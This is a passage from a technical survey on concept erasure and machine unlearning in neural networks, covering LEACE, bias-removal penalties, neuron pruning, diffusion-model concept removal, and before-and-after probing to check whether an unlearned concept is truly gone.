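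LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. Belrose and colleagues tried to remove part-of-speech information from the language model BERT with both methods, using 18 possible tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a classifier could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one.

Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE to every layer of larger language models, fitting it to each layer only after editing the layers before it, because each edit changes what the next layer receives. In LLaMA 7B, removing part-of-speech information this way raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. A similar method that does not adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24. The two methods remove the same linear information, so the second method's extra loss probably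 comes from damage to other information. An experimenter using only the second method would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### What LEACE does not guarantee

A nonlinear function can still recover a concept when the averages are equal. Suppose an activation is 1 or −1 without the concept and 3 or −3 with it. Both averages are zero, so LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer could compute max(0, x − 2) + max(0, −x − 2), which is 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise. Convolutional networks do this kind of calculation in every layer. Belrose and colleagues suspect that preventing all nonlinear recovery without destroying other information is infeasible in general. They also suggest that a network trained under such a constraint might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly.

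Even some linear scores can remain informative. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about the area under the ROC curve, which measures how often a score ranks an example with the concept above one without it. Suppose nine out of ten images with the concept score 1, the tenth scores −9, and all images without it score 0. Both groups average 0, but a cut-off of 0.5 classifies 95% of a balanced set correctly. This does not contradict the proof, because accuracy is not a convex loss.

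The averages also only need to match over the whole dataset. If dogs raise an activation by 1 indoors and lower it by 1 outdoors, the two effects can cancel, but someone who knows where a picture was taken can still tell from the activation whether it shows a dog. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes removal over all the data from removal within each group of the task. It also describes SPLINCE, a later method that keeps LEACE's guarantee while preserving the relationship between the activations and the task's labels.

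Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by removing gender from BERT's representations of short biographies and using a linear classifier to predict each person's profession. Accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, while the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. This may be because the gap compares men and women within each profession, where LEACE does not require their average representations to be equal.

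If LEACE were applied to a convolutional layer with each position treated as a separate example, it would guard only single positions, and a classifier that combines several could still detect the concept. Treating conv5's 43,264 activations as one vector avoids this, but would require estimating a covariance matrix with more than 900 million distinct entries.

### Unlearning a bias through a concept direction

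Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, used concept vectors to stop image classifiers from relying on misleading cues. In one experiment, they added a timestamp to half of the training photographs of tench, a type of fish, so that the network learned to treat timestamps as evidence for that class. In two others, they brightened hand X-rays from one age group and hid a message in the pixels of skin photographs from one class. The fourth cue was already present in pictures of celebrities, where people with visible collars were less likely to have blonde hair.

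They represented each cue by its pattern in the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, the pattern's cosine with the average change caused by adding the cue was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.6 for classifier weights. They then froze the network up to that layer and trained the rest for ten passes through the data with an extra penalty,

L = (∇f(a) · h)²,

where a stands for the layer's activations, f(a) for the output and h for the cue's pattern. The product ∇f(a) · h is the same quantity that TCAV uses, so the penalty is zero when a small step along the cue's direction leaves the output unchanged.

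The table compares this penalty with a projection that sets the component along h to its average over images without the cue. Each cell gives accuracy on clean images, then accuracy on images with the cue.

| Network and task | No correction | Projection | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, bone age | 78.8 / 49.8 | 78.9 / 77.4 | 78.8 / 77.7 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 68.7 / 43.5 | 68.3 / 62.6 | 68.5 / 62.6 |
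| VGG-16, hair colour | 93.7 / 82.8 | 56.6 / 60.8 | 93.6 / 92.6 |
| ResNet-18, skin lesions | 81.8 / 56.8 | 60.8 / 59.9 | 78.5 / 71.2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 73.9 / 53.2 | 74.1 / 54.6 | 73.9 / 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, skin lesions | 84.2 / 62.9 | 19.7 / 29.6 | 78.7 / 75.6 |

The gradient penalty gave the best accuracy on images with the cue in all twelve combinations of network and task, with one tie. However, it lowered accuracy on clean skin photographs by 5.5 points in EfficientNet-B0. The projection did almost as well in some cases and ruined the network in others. This may be because projecting out h also removes any unrelated information along that direction, just as zeroing filter 1 removed noise as well as the concept. LEACE would subtract less, but Dreyer and colleagues did not include it in the comparison.

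The penalty can also apply to a single class, which masking and projection cannot do. Timestamps should not affect whether a network classifies an image as a tench, but similar features are useful for recognising digital clocks. Dreyer and colleagues found that projection significantly reduced accuracy on such related classes. Penalising only the "tench" output preserved that accuracy, while penalising every output reduced it about as much as projection did.

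TCAV scores suggested that the networks had largely stopped using the cues. In VGG-16, the score for brightness fell from 0.86 to 0.52, where 0.5 means no consistent effect. But this test uses the same vector as the training penalty, so it could miss a dependence that the vector does not capture. Pahde and colleagues later tested the method with the true direction for each image. In EfficientNet-B0, the score's distance from 0.5 (at most 0.5) fell only from 0.46 to 0.37 for brightness and from 0.39 to 0.38 for timestamps on skin photographs. TCAV scores don't measure the size of the effect, which may have shrunk more. In VGG-16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26%.

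The gradient penalty changes how a network uses a cue without removing the cue from its representation. All the layers up to the last convolutional one stay frozen, so they respond to a timestamp as before. That is enough to correct a bias, but an engineer who wants the network to stop representing the concept would also have to change those layers.

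## Does finding the concept first lead to better unlearning?

Switching off every filter labelled "dog" may make a network worse at recognising dogs, but this doesn't show that the labels were useful, because switching off the same number of filters at random might do just as much harm. Knowing a concept's location helps if a change made there damages the target concept more, or other concepts less, than the same change made elsewhere. It should also give better results than unlearning methods that ignore location.

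A direct test would be to choose filters in a convolutional network with Network Dissection, or directions with Net2Vec, unlearn a concept there, and compare the result with unlearning at randomly chosen filters or directions. Each experiment below differs from this test in how it finds the concept, the type of network it uses, or both.

### Pruning labelled neurons in audio transformers

*AND* (Audio Network Dissection; Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) adapts Network Dissection to transformers that recognise sounds. Audio has no equivalent of Broden's pixel labels that covers enough classes, so the method uses text captions, which one model writes for every recording. For each neuron, a language model then summarises what the captions of the most activating recordings have in common. The method drops any points that also appear in the summary for the least activating recordings, since they would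 fit almost any sound.

To test whether these labels help with unlearning, Wu and colleagues used a dataset with 50 classes of sound, such as "cow" and "water drops". For each class, they set every neuron with that label to zero and measured how the network's confidence changed on that class and on the other 49. They tried three ways of labelling a neuron. The first used the classes that appeared in the neuron's summary. The other two used the three classes that best matched its activations, with the match computed from either the captions or the recordings themselves.

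| Network | How neurons were chosen | Neurons removed | Change on target class | Change on other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | at random | 3,000 | −13.52 | −13.48 |
| AST | summary | 2,808 | −10.73 | −6.83 |
| AST | match with captions | 3,317 | −7.18 | −7.41 |
| AST | match with recordings | 3,317 | −4.19 | −4.03 |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | at random | 3,000 | −0.55 | −0.55 |
| BEATs, fine-tuned | summary | 2,677 | −2.00 | −0.51 |
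| BEATs, frozen | at random | 3,000 | −0.72 | −0.73 |
| BEATs, frozen | summary | 2,906 | −0.65 | −0.55 |

AST learned from labelled sounds throughout, whereas BEATs first learned from unlabelled audio. The fine-tuned version of BEATs then trained the whole network on the 50 classes, and the frozen version trained only the final layer.

In AST, removing random neurons hurt the target class more than removing the labelled ones did. Without that random baseline, the drop of 10.73 from removing labelled neurons would have looked like successful unlearning. The summary labels still made the damage more selective, since other classes lost only 64% as much confidence as the target, compared with just as much when the neurons were random. The results for the fine-tuned BEATs give clearer support for using labels. Removing its labelled neurons did more than three times as much damage to the target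 as removing random ones, and slightly less damage to other classes.

The other two ways of labelling were no more selective than chance in any of the three networks. This is surprising for the caption method, which had labelled all of AST's output neurons correctly. Researchers often test labelling methods on output neurons because their true meaning is known, but the caption method passed that test and still wasn't useful for choosing which hidden neurons to remove.

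Removing neurons barely affected the frozen BEATs, whichever neurons were chosen. Wu and colleagues suggest that networks trained without labels have more backup neurons that can take over when others are lost. Another possible explanation is that the neuron labels were poor. The share of neurons they judged uninterpretable fell with depth in AST but stayed about the same across the layers of the frozen BEATs. Fong and Vedaldi's results for self-supervised image networks also suggested that concepts were spread over more filters.

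Averages over 49 classes don't show which classes suffer the most collateral damage. When Wu and colleagues removed "water drops" from the fine-tuned BEATs, the network also became much less confident about "toilet flush" and "pouring water", while unrelated sounds were affected less. An engineer would need to check the most similar concepts separately.

Another experiment on AST may explain why its labels were only partly selective. Removing neurons whose summaries contained basic descriptions, such as "loud" or "high-pitched", hurt accuracy more than removing neurons with more abstract descriptions, such as "dramatic". But removing the neurons for any one basic description had a much smaller effect. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network identifies sounds by combining basic features. If so, most neurons labelled "water drops" may also help to recognise other sounds.

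### Unlearning a class with relevance scores

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, worked with convolutional image classifiers, but their way of locating a class differs from both Network Dissection and Net2Vec. It starts from the network's score for the class and passes that score back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons that contributed to it. If a_k is the activation of neuron k and w_kj its weight to neuron j in the next layer, its relevance is

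R_k = Σ_j [ a_k w_kj / Σ_i a_i w_ij ] · R_j.

For example, if two neurons contribute 8 and 2 to a "dog" score of 10, they receive relevance scores of 8 and 2.

Chang and colleagues computed these scores for a few dozen images of the class that were not in the training set. They then found the neurons in one fully connected layer that most often ranked among the most relevant, and set all their incoming weights to zero. The table compares this with three alternatives. Each cell gives accuracy on the forgotten class, then on the remaining classes.

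| Dataset and network | Relevant neurons zeroed | Retrained without the class | Trained on random labels for the class | Noise added to the relevant neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ALLCNN | 0% / 97% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 97% | 35% / 68% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 3% / 97% | 0% / 96% | 0% / 90% | 95% / 79% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1% / 82% | 0% / 82% | 0% / 82% | 21% / 56% |

Zeroing the relevant neurons gave results very close to those of retraining from scratch. It also matched retraining in VGG-16 on a set of ImageNet photographs, with 0% accuracy on the forgotten class and 83% on the rest. The main advantage was speed. On CIFAR-100, it took about half a second, compared with ten minutes for retraining.

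It is less clear from the results whether the location was necessary. Training on random labels, which ignores location, gave practically the same accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although it took about two minutes on CIFAR-100. The comparison did not include removing randomly chosen neurons. The last column also shows that a good location is not enough by itself. On CIFAR-10, adding noise to the relevant neurons left accuracy on the target at 95% and reduced accuracy on the other classes to 79%.

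Chang and colleagues did not edit the output layer because they thought that would only suppress the answer. Much the same objection applies to the layer they did edit, because it comes after the convolutional layers and editing it leaves their filters unchanged. Relevance scores also start from an output of the network, so an engineer could not use them in this form to find "wheel" in a network that only has an output for "car". Network Dissection and Net2Vec need only labelled pictures of wheels.

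### Concept weights in image generators

Much recent work on unlearning concerns diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step, guided by a written prompt. The next two studies use Stable Diffusion 1.5. Its attention layers relate positions in the picture to each other, and its cross-attention layers relate those positions to words in the prompt. Both studies look for "concept neurons", a term they use for single weights, which are much smaller units than filters.

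Deng, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Forget-It-All*, score each weight by

|w| · ‖X‖ · |cos(X, Y)|,

where X is the list of inputs that the weight multiplies and Y is the list of outputs it helps to produce. A weight scores highly if it is large, receives strong inputs and pushes the output in a consistent direction. They compare the scores for prompts that contain the concept ("a golf ball on the table") with the scores for prompts that do not ("a table"). Weights that respond to the concept strongly and throughout the generation process are set to zero, without any retraining.

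In the test shown in the table, each method had to remove five kinds of object and keep five others. A classifier then checked the generated pictures for these objects. ConceptPrune and SalUn also select weights for the concept, while the last three methods edit or retrain the cross-attention layers without selecting weights this way.

| Method | Selects weights for the concept | Removed objects still recognised | Kept objects recognised |
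|---|---|---|---|
| Forget-It-All | yes | 2.1% | 76.7% |
| ConceptPrune | yes | 2.7% | 52.4% |
| SalUn | yes | 22.3% | 77.4% |
| UCE | no | 5.5% | 71.9% |
| ESD | no | 26.6% | 72.2% |
| MACE | no | 58.5% | 78.2% |

Forget-It-All had the best overall balance, but UCE came fairly close without selecting weights, and ConceptPrune did much more damage to the kept objects. Even Forget-It-All damaged them substantially, since the classifier recognised far fewer of them than the roughly 94% it had recognised in pictures from the original model. These comparisons are between complete methods that differ in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of locating the concept first.

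Deng and colleagues also tested variations of their own method, and these results are more informative. The choice of layer mattered a great deal. When they tried to remove all ten objects, recognition fell to 1.9% if they zeroed weights in the second half of the feed-forward layers, which follow the attention layers. It stayed at 73.4% if they zeroed one set of cross-attention weights by the same procedure.

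They also found that a few weights respond to most of the target concepts, and kept these on the assumption that they help to generate pictures in general. For the ten objects, the method selected 207,571 weights and spared the 1,348 that responded to at least six objects. The score for how well other pictures matched their prompts fell from 31.42 in the original model to 28.32 when all the selected weights were zeroed, but only to 29.46 when the shared ones were spared. Fewer than 1% of the selected weights therefore accounted for more than a third of the loss. Sparing them raised recognition of the removed objects only from 1.6% to 1.9%.

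An engineer could try the same with filters by sparing those that Network Dissection or Net2Vec matches with many concepts. Fong and Vedaldi's counts suggest that such filters exist. But a filter serves many more purposes than a single weight does, so sparing one might leave more of the target concept in the network.

### When the location changes during training

*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) selects weights only in the cross-attention layers. The method uses CLIP to score how well a generated picture matches the concept's name, then calculates how much a small change in each weight would alter that score. The weights with unusually large effects count as concept neurons.

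As a check, Mansi and colleagues switched off the selected weights without retraining. After they switched off all 14 weights for "dog", the model still generated dogs. Switching off 23 weights for "Van Gogh" removed his style but also spoiled unrelated pictures, such as a realistic picture of a man. They conclude that information about a concept is spread across the network. However, their evidence is only example pictures, and 14 weights is a tiny fraction of the model. Deng and colleagues did remove objects by zeroing weights, but they zeroed about 200,000 to remove ten objects, and in different layers.

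Mansi and colleagues instead retrain the selected weights to reduce their influence on the concept, and repeat the selection after every training step. They found that the set of selected weights changes as the model learns, so an initial selection soon becomes outdated. They compared this method, TRuST, with other methods for removing nudity. In the table, attack success is how often an attacker with full access to the model could find prompts that brought the content back. The last column shows how much the quality of other pictures changed, where lower is better.

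| Method | Weights it changes | Attack success | Change in picture quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | 79.7% | 0 |
| UCE | cross-attention layers | 43.0% | 1.28 |
| MACE | cross-attention layers | 17.6% | 0.09 |
| SalUn | selected once | 32.0% | 27.31 |
| TRuST | selected again at every step | 1.2% | 0.016 |

SalUn did worse than MACE on both measures, even though it selects weights for the concept and MACE does not. TRuST did much better than either. Mansi and colleagues tested how much of this came from updating the selection by building a version of SalUn that reselects its weights at every step. This version damaged nearby concepts less and needed 900 training steps instead of 1,300, although the extra calculations tripled the running time. TRuST needed only 100 steps. Updating the selection therefore helps, but most of TRuST's improvement seems to come from its other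 changes, which include selecting weights with CLIP and using a different training loss.

Selecting the right weights was not enough to protect similar concepts. TRuST's loss includes a term that preserves other concepts, using 350 pictures and prompts. Without this term, unlearning "dog" also damaged pictures of cats, but not of mountains or rocks. One would expect this from Net2Vec's segmentation vectors, in which "cat" is the nearest neighbour of "dog".

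When Mansi and colleagues used a stricter threshold that selected 7 weights instead of 15, unlearning reached the same score but took 300 steps instead of 110. Because both sets worked, neither can be described as the one place where the model stores the concept.

### From a concept to sparse autoencoder features

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026) starts from a named concept and searches for the sparse autoencoder features that represent it. The tests used SDXL-Turbo, another diffusion model. Like Network Dissection, ESSI uses outlines of the concept, but a segmentation model draws them automatically.

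For each feature, ESSI calculates its share of the total activity inside the outlines of the target object and subtracts its share inside the outlines of other objects. It ranks the features by this difference and keeps the fewest top features, up to 64, that a linear classifier needs to tell the object from its surroundings almost as well as with all of them. To remove the object, ESSI weakens or reverses these features until another classifier, trained on the original activations, detects the object in no more than 5% of the positions where it detected the object before.

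Baker compared ESSI with other ways of choosing features on 20 kinds of object. Adaptive Thresholding repeatedly trains a classifier and keeps its most important features, much as Fong and Vedaldi kept the filters with the largest weights. SAeUron scores features much as ESSI does, but averages over the whole picture and generates test pictures to decide how many features to use. Each table cell gives the share of target pictures in which a classifier no longer recognised the object, followed by the classifier's accuracy on pictures of other objects.

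| Method | Removal strength set by the classifier | Removal strength chosen by testing generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ESSI | 67.6% / 99.0% | 82.7% / 99.5% |
| Adaptive Thresholding | 66.8% / 99.2% | 69.4% / 99.6% |
| SAeUron | 72.2% / 97.8% | 93.7% / 98.3% |

SAeUron removed more of the target objects even though it does not use outlines, so knowing exactly where the object is in each picture gave no clear advantage in removal. ESSI did preserve other objects slightly better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the outlines, because SAeUron also chose its number of features by testing how well they removed the concept.

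ESSI chose its features with about 9,000 times fewer calculations than SAeUron's search, but that figure is for the version that removed 67.6% of the objects. Generating pictures to choose a better removal strength raised ESSI's total computation to about an eighth of SAeUron's.

The results for Adaptive Thresholding suggest that the features that best help a classifier detect a concept are not always the best ones to change. This would fit Haufe and colleagues' warning about classifier weights. The evidence is limited because Adaptive Thresholding and ESSI performed almost equally when the classifier set the removal strength.

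The first column also shows why checking the edited layer is not enough. The target in ESSI is to leave at most 5% of the detected positions detectable, yet almost a third of the target pictures still showed the object. Even the strongest setting may have missed the 5% target for some objects. Baker also notes that later layers and the written prompt can restore the concept. An image classifier has no prompt, but its later layers could also restore the concept.

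### Doubts from language models

Researchers who study language models have questioned whether locating knowledge helps to remove it at all. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), earlier work, including a study by Hase and colleagues (2023) on editing facts, found that success in editing or unlearning was not causally related to changing the parameters that localisation methods had selected. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) examined the question for unlearning in *Does localization inform unlearning?*

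One possible reason is that an edit can change a model's answer without changing the part of the model that stores the original information. For example, a later layer could stop using the output of an earlier one. If researchers examined only the model's answers, an edit in the wrong place would then look as successful as one in the right place.

Poor localisation methods could also explain the result. This is hard to check because researchers usually don't know which parameters store a piece of knowledge. *LACUNA* points out that judging one localisation method by its agreement with another is circular, since both could be wrong. Likewise, if Network Dissection and Net2Vec identify different filters for "dog", their scores cannot show which filters the network relies on.

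Boglioni and colleagues avoid the circularity by training language models with one billion and seven billion parameters to store certain new information in chosen weights, then testing whether unlearning methods change those weights. Current methods targeted them imprecisely, but a simple method worked well when given the correct location. Location may therefore matter for unlearning, and the problem may be that current methods don't find it accurately. However, knowledge from ordinary training may be less concentrated than this planted knowledge, in which case even perfect localisation would help less.

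*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that the kind of location matters. When a language model is given an athlete's name and has to name the sport, some layers look up facts about the athlete, and later ones extract the sport for the answer. A common way to locate knowledge is to find the components that most affect the answer, but this may favour the extraction stage. Guo and colleagues expect edits at the lookup stage to be more robust, because if only the extraction changes, the sport is still present in the model's activations and an attacker could extract it another way.

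To help find the lookup stage, they trained logistic regressions to predict the sport from the activations at different layers. This is close to Net2Vec's classification task, but they used it to find where the information appears, not to choose a direction to remove. Chang and colleagues' relevance scores instead measure effects on the output, so on this argument the scores would tend to locate where a network uses a concept, even if the network represented it much earlier.

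### Does it help if concepts are more separate?

Even if a concept is located correctly, the location may be hard to use for unlearning if the same parts of the network serve other concepts. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this with language models that differed in how much structure they shared between biology and other subjects. They call this sharing entanglement.

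They trained six models with 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In every block of each model, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During some training steps, biology articles could change only these reserved parts, and the model had to process some non-biology articles without them. These steps made up 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of training in the six models. As their share increased, the final-layer activations for biology became more distinct from those for unrelated subjects, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

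The researchers then applied three standard unlearning methods to each model, without using information about which part was reserved. They compared the damage to performance on unrelated subjects at the same increase in prediction loss on biology.

| Unlearning method | Damage in the most entangled model compared with the least entangled ones |
|---|---|
| Raise the loss on biology while training on other text | about 4 times as high |
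| Push activations for biology text in random directions | about 4 times as high |
| Move the weights away from their original values while training on other text | about 1.3 times as high |

The first of these results is the clearest. With the method that uses random directions, the model with 20% special steps did about as well as the least entangled ones, and the damage was small in all six models. With the method that moves the weights, the error ranges overlapped. Subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, were harder to protect than unrelated ones, but the damage to them was also generally smaller in the less entangled models.

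This is stronger evidence than earlier studies provided, because the text and the unlearning methods stayed the same. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training could also have changed other properties of the models, possibly including where knowledge is located. Special steps confine biology to a small part of the network, so unlearning may have caused less damage partly because the knowledge was more concentrated. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, and in practice they may often occur together.

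### What applies to convolutional filters

Some of these lessons apply to any type of network. Any experiment that removes filters needs a random baseline, because removing enough filters of any kind will damage the target. In Zhou and colleagues' ablations, a few well-chosen filters mattered far more to a class than random ones did, so in this respect the evidence for convolutional networks is better than the audio results. But they chose those filters by how much damage removing them caused, not by Network Dissection's labels. The closest test of the labels is the generator of church pictures, where switching off the tree filters only partly removed the trees.

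A concept's location can also change when a convolutional network is retrained, as Zhou and colleagues saw when they retrained AlexNet on scenes. An engineer who unlearns a concept by retraining selected filters should therefore relabel the filters along the way. It is not known whether relabeling after every step would improve unlearning as it did in Stable Diffusion, and running all of Broden through the network each time would be slow. A smaller set of images might be enough to update the selection.

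Unlearning a concept also damaged similar ones in audio transformers, image generators and language models, so it probably does in convolutional classifiers too. Filter 66, which responds to sheep, horses and cows, is an obvious place to expect this damage. Using the cosine between two Net2Vec vectors to measure entanglement is more speculative. Wybitul and colleagues compared whole subjects using the final layer of a language model, so their fourfold difference cannot be used to estimate how much harder "dog" is to remove when its cosine with "cat" is 0.81 instead of 0.4.

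The distinction between lookup and extraction is also hard to transfer to image classifiers. A language model has to retrieve a fact about an athlete that is not in the prompt, while an image classifier recognises a dog from the pixels it receives. The nearest equivalent would be to edit the layers where "dog" first becomes recognisable instead of those that turn it into an answer. This may remove the concept more thoroughly, but earlier filters also serve more concepts, so editing them could do more damage to the others.

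*LACUNA*'s approach would be easier to adapt. Researchers could train a convolutional network so that pictures of dogs change only a few reserved filters, as Wybitul and colleagues did with biology. They could then check whether Network Dissection and Net2Vec find those filters, and whether unlearning works better on them than on the filters the two methods select. Knowledge about dogs would be more separate in this network than in an ordinary one, so a method that failed to find the reserved filters would be unlikely to do better in an ordinary network.

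## Checking whether an unlearned concept is gone

An engineer who has changed a network to remove "dog" can run Network Dissection and Net2Vec again to look for what is left. The two methods are better suited to this than to choosing what to change. If a concept vector outlines dogs in new pictures after the change, the layer still contains information about dogs, even though the vector may be a poor guide to which filters to cut.

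### Why accuracy is not enough

In *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning*, Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) tested the usual checks for unlearning with a deliberately superficial method. They took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, froze everything except the final linear layer, and retrained that layer to copy the original outputs with the score for one class set to minus infinity. This took 6.2 seconds. The network no longer recognised the class. On a standard privacy test, which tries to tell from the outputs whether a picture was in the training data, it scored closer to a network retrained without the class than networks produced by five published methods did. But its convolutional filters were unchanged, so Network Dissection would have given them the same labels.

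*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves that matching a retrained network's outputs exactly on every training image does not show that a concept is gone. For example, if the final layer uses only the sum of two filters' activations, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second for every picture of a dog leaves the output unchanged. But the difference between the activations rises by 2, which can help a linear classifier pick out the dogs.

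Common unlearning methods seem to do something similar. In a well-trained classifier, the final layer's weights for a class point in nearly the same direction as the average activations for that class. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning preserved this alignment for the retained classes but turned the forgotten class's weights away from its average activations. When they applied the same methods to only the final layer, the accuracy figures looked about as good as when they applied them to the whole network.

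### A before-and-after protocol

Before unlearning, the engineer scores every filter in several layers against all the concepts in the probe dataset, and fits concept vectors for the target, its nearest neighbours and some unrelated concepts. If the target is "dog", the neighbours could be "cat", "horse" and "muzzle", and an unrelated concept could be "house". After unlearning, the engineer repeats this on the changed network, with new thresholds and newly fitted vectors. A new vector for the target is needed because the old one can show only whether the concept has left its old direction.

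The scoring images should not be used in the unlearning or the fitting, because a network may learn to suppress its response only to particular pictures of dogs. Scores from before the unlearning also help with rare concepts, for which Net2Vec often fails. If a vector fitted on 50 images worked before the unlearning and one fitted on the same 50 fails afterwards, a shortage of images is unlikely to be the reason.

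Network Dissection can miss that a filter has been weakened, because it sets each filter's threshold from that filter's own activations. If unlearning divides all of a filter's activations by 100, the threshold falls by the same factor, so the mask and IoU stay the same. The filter keeps its label even though its signal to the next layer is 100 times weaker. The engineer should therefore also record the filter's average activation on the concept. A filter that outputs zero everywhere has no top 0.5% of activations and should be left out.

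A network retrained without the concept provides the reference. The IoU scores in this table are invented.

| Concept | Measure | Original | Unlearned | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | best filter | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Dog | refitted vector | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Cat | refitted vector | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| House | refitted vector | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The refitted vector still outlines dogs nearly as well as it did before unlearning. Unlearning lowers its score by only 0.03, compared with 0.15 for retraining, so 80% of the gap between the original and the retrained network remains. This is easy to miss because no filter counts as a dog detector any more and the other concepts are almost unharmed.

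The next table gives the main outcomes. "Works" means clearly better than in the retrained network.

| Best filter | Refitted vector | Non-linear classifier | Likely state of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | works | works | Single filters still match the concept |
| fails | works | works | A combination of filters carries the concept |
| fails | fails | works | The concept is present in a form that a weighted sum cannot read |
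| fails | fails | fails | These tests find no trace |

In the second case, unlearning has spread the concept across more filters, or other filters already carried it. Comparing the old and new weights can help show which. Bau and colleagues' random rotation is an extreme example of spreading, since it removed most detectors without losing any information. The third case can arise even after a perfect linear erasure, because LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. If the scores for unrelated concepts fall too, the change has damaged the layer in general, and a low score for "dog" is weak evidence of selective removal.

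Unlearning can succeed even if a vector still detects the concept, because some methods have a narrower aim. *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a method for image-text models that breaks the link between a concept's pictures and its name. A linear classifier could still separate the pictures afterwards, as one would expect.

For many concepts, no suitable retrained network exists. Leaving a class out of the training data is simple, but leaving out every picture that contains a wheel would also remove most vehicles. Jeon and colleagues suggest that another unlearned network can serve as the reference, but a match then shows only that the two networks have unlearned the concept equally well.

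### Looking for the concept in new places

The engineer has to search the whole layer again because further training moves concepts between filters. When Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet on a new task, only a little over half of the conv5 filters kept their concept. Someone who checked only the filters already labelled "dog" would have missed the new dog detectors that appeared when the network was retrained from Places to ImageNet.

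Some filters also changed label several times during training. The filter that went from white dogs to waterfalls was labelled "white" and then "crystalline" in between, so a check midway through training could have recorded a temporary label. Another went from "hair" to "dog" early on. In the network retrained on Places, the number of different object detectors fell and then rose, so a drop in detectors soon after unlearning may not last.

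A filter's label can change for reasons other than unlearning. Yan and colleagues found that labels can change when only the probe images do, and additional training might also change them. To control for both, the engineer could relabel the original network using different probe images, and train another copy for the same number of steps without trying to remove anything. Only changes larger than those seen in both controls count as evidence about the unlearning.

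Language models present the same difficulty. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked circuits as Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B were fine-tuned. A circuit is the set of a model's connections that most affect its answers on a task. The circuits moved even for tasks the models had already mastered. Connections involving attention layers, which pass information between words, changed more than those in the feed-forward layers, which earlier studies associate with factual knowledge.

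They then tested whether a circuit found beforehand helps in choosing which parts to train. They trained either all of Mistral-7B, 800 weight matrices from the circuit, or 800 random ones. On arithmetic, training either set of 800 worked better than training the whole model, but the circuit matrices were not substantially better than the random ones. The table gives their unlearning results. Each cell shows the error rate on the target, where higher means more forgetting, and then accuracy on general questions.

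| Target | Whole model | Random parts | Circuit found beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology knowledge | 68.5% / 46.7% | 71.6% / 44.1% | 73.6% / 45.7% |
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 87.3% / 32.4% | 95.2% / 35.9% | 95.5% / 36.7% |

The circuit helped a little more with biology than with the pattern task. Chen and colleagues argue that this is because the feed-forward layers are more stable, and that earlier successes with localisation depended on testing this kind of knowledge. Two tasks are little evidence for that claim, and even on biology the circuit beat random parts by only about two points. In a further experiment on arithmetic, Chen and colleagues took the circuit that had formed by the end of an ordinary fine-tuning run and used it to choose what to train from the start. This worked much better, which suggests that the old circuits failed at least partly because they were out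 of date.

### Comparing with a retrained network

A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on a network's activations, works much like Net2Vec's classification task. Gao et al. and Yong et al. both used probes to look for a forgotten class in image classifiers. The table gives the probes' accuracy on that class. The unlearned networks themselves were less than 4% accurate on it in every case.

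| Network | CIFAR-10 (Gao) | CIFAR-100 (Gao) | CIFAR-10 (Yong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 98.2% |
| Retrained without the class | 77.4% | 85.2% | 45.1% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 46.0% |
| UNSIR | 85.3% | 73.6% | 54.2% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | not tested |
| SalUn | 92.6% | 77.8% | not tested |
| SSD | not tested | not tested | 70.2% |
| POUR-P | not tested | not tested | 83.4% |

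A probe can find a class even in a network that never trained on it, so the figures for the unlearned networks don't by themselves show that hardly anything was forgotten. In Yong and colleagues' experiments, the forgotten class was airplanes, and features learned for birds and ships probably help to recognise airplanes too. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) therefore measures how far a probe's accuracy exceeds that of the same probe on a network retrained without the class.

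By that standard, random labels and SalUn left clear traces on CIFAR-10, with probe scores about 15 points above the retrained network's, while SCRUB left none that the probe could detect. On CIFAR-100, every unlearned network in the table scored below the retrained one, and so did the original. That comparison covers a single class with 100 test pictures, so the result may be peculiar to that class. When Gao and colleagues removed ten classes instead, the probe scored 75.9% on the original network and 60.9% on the retrained one.

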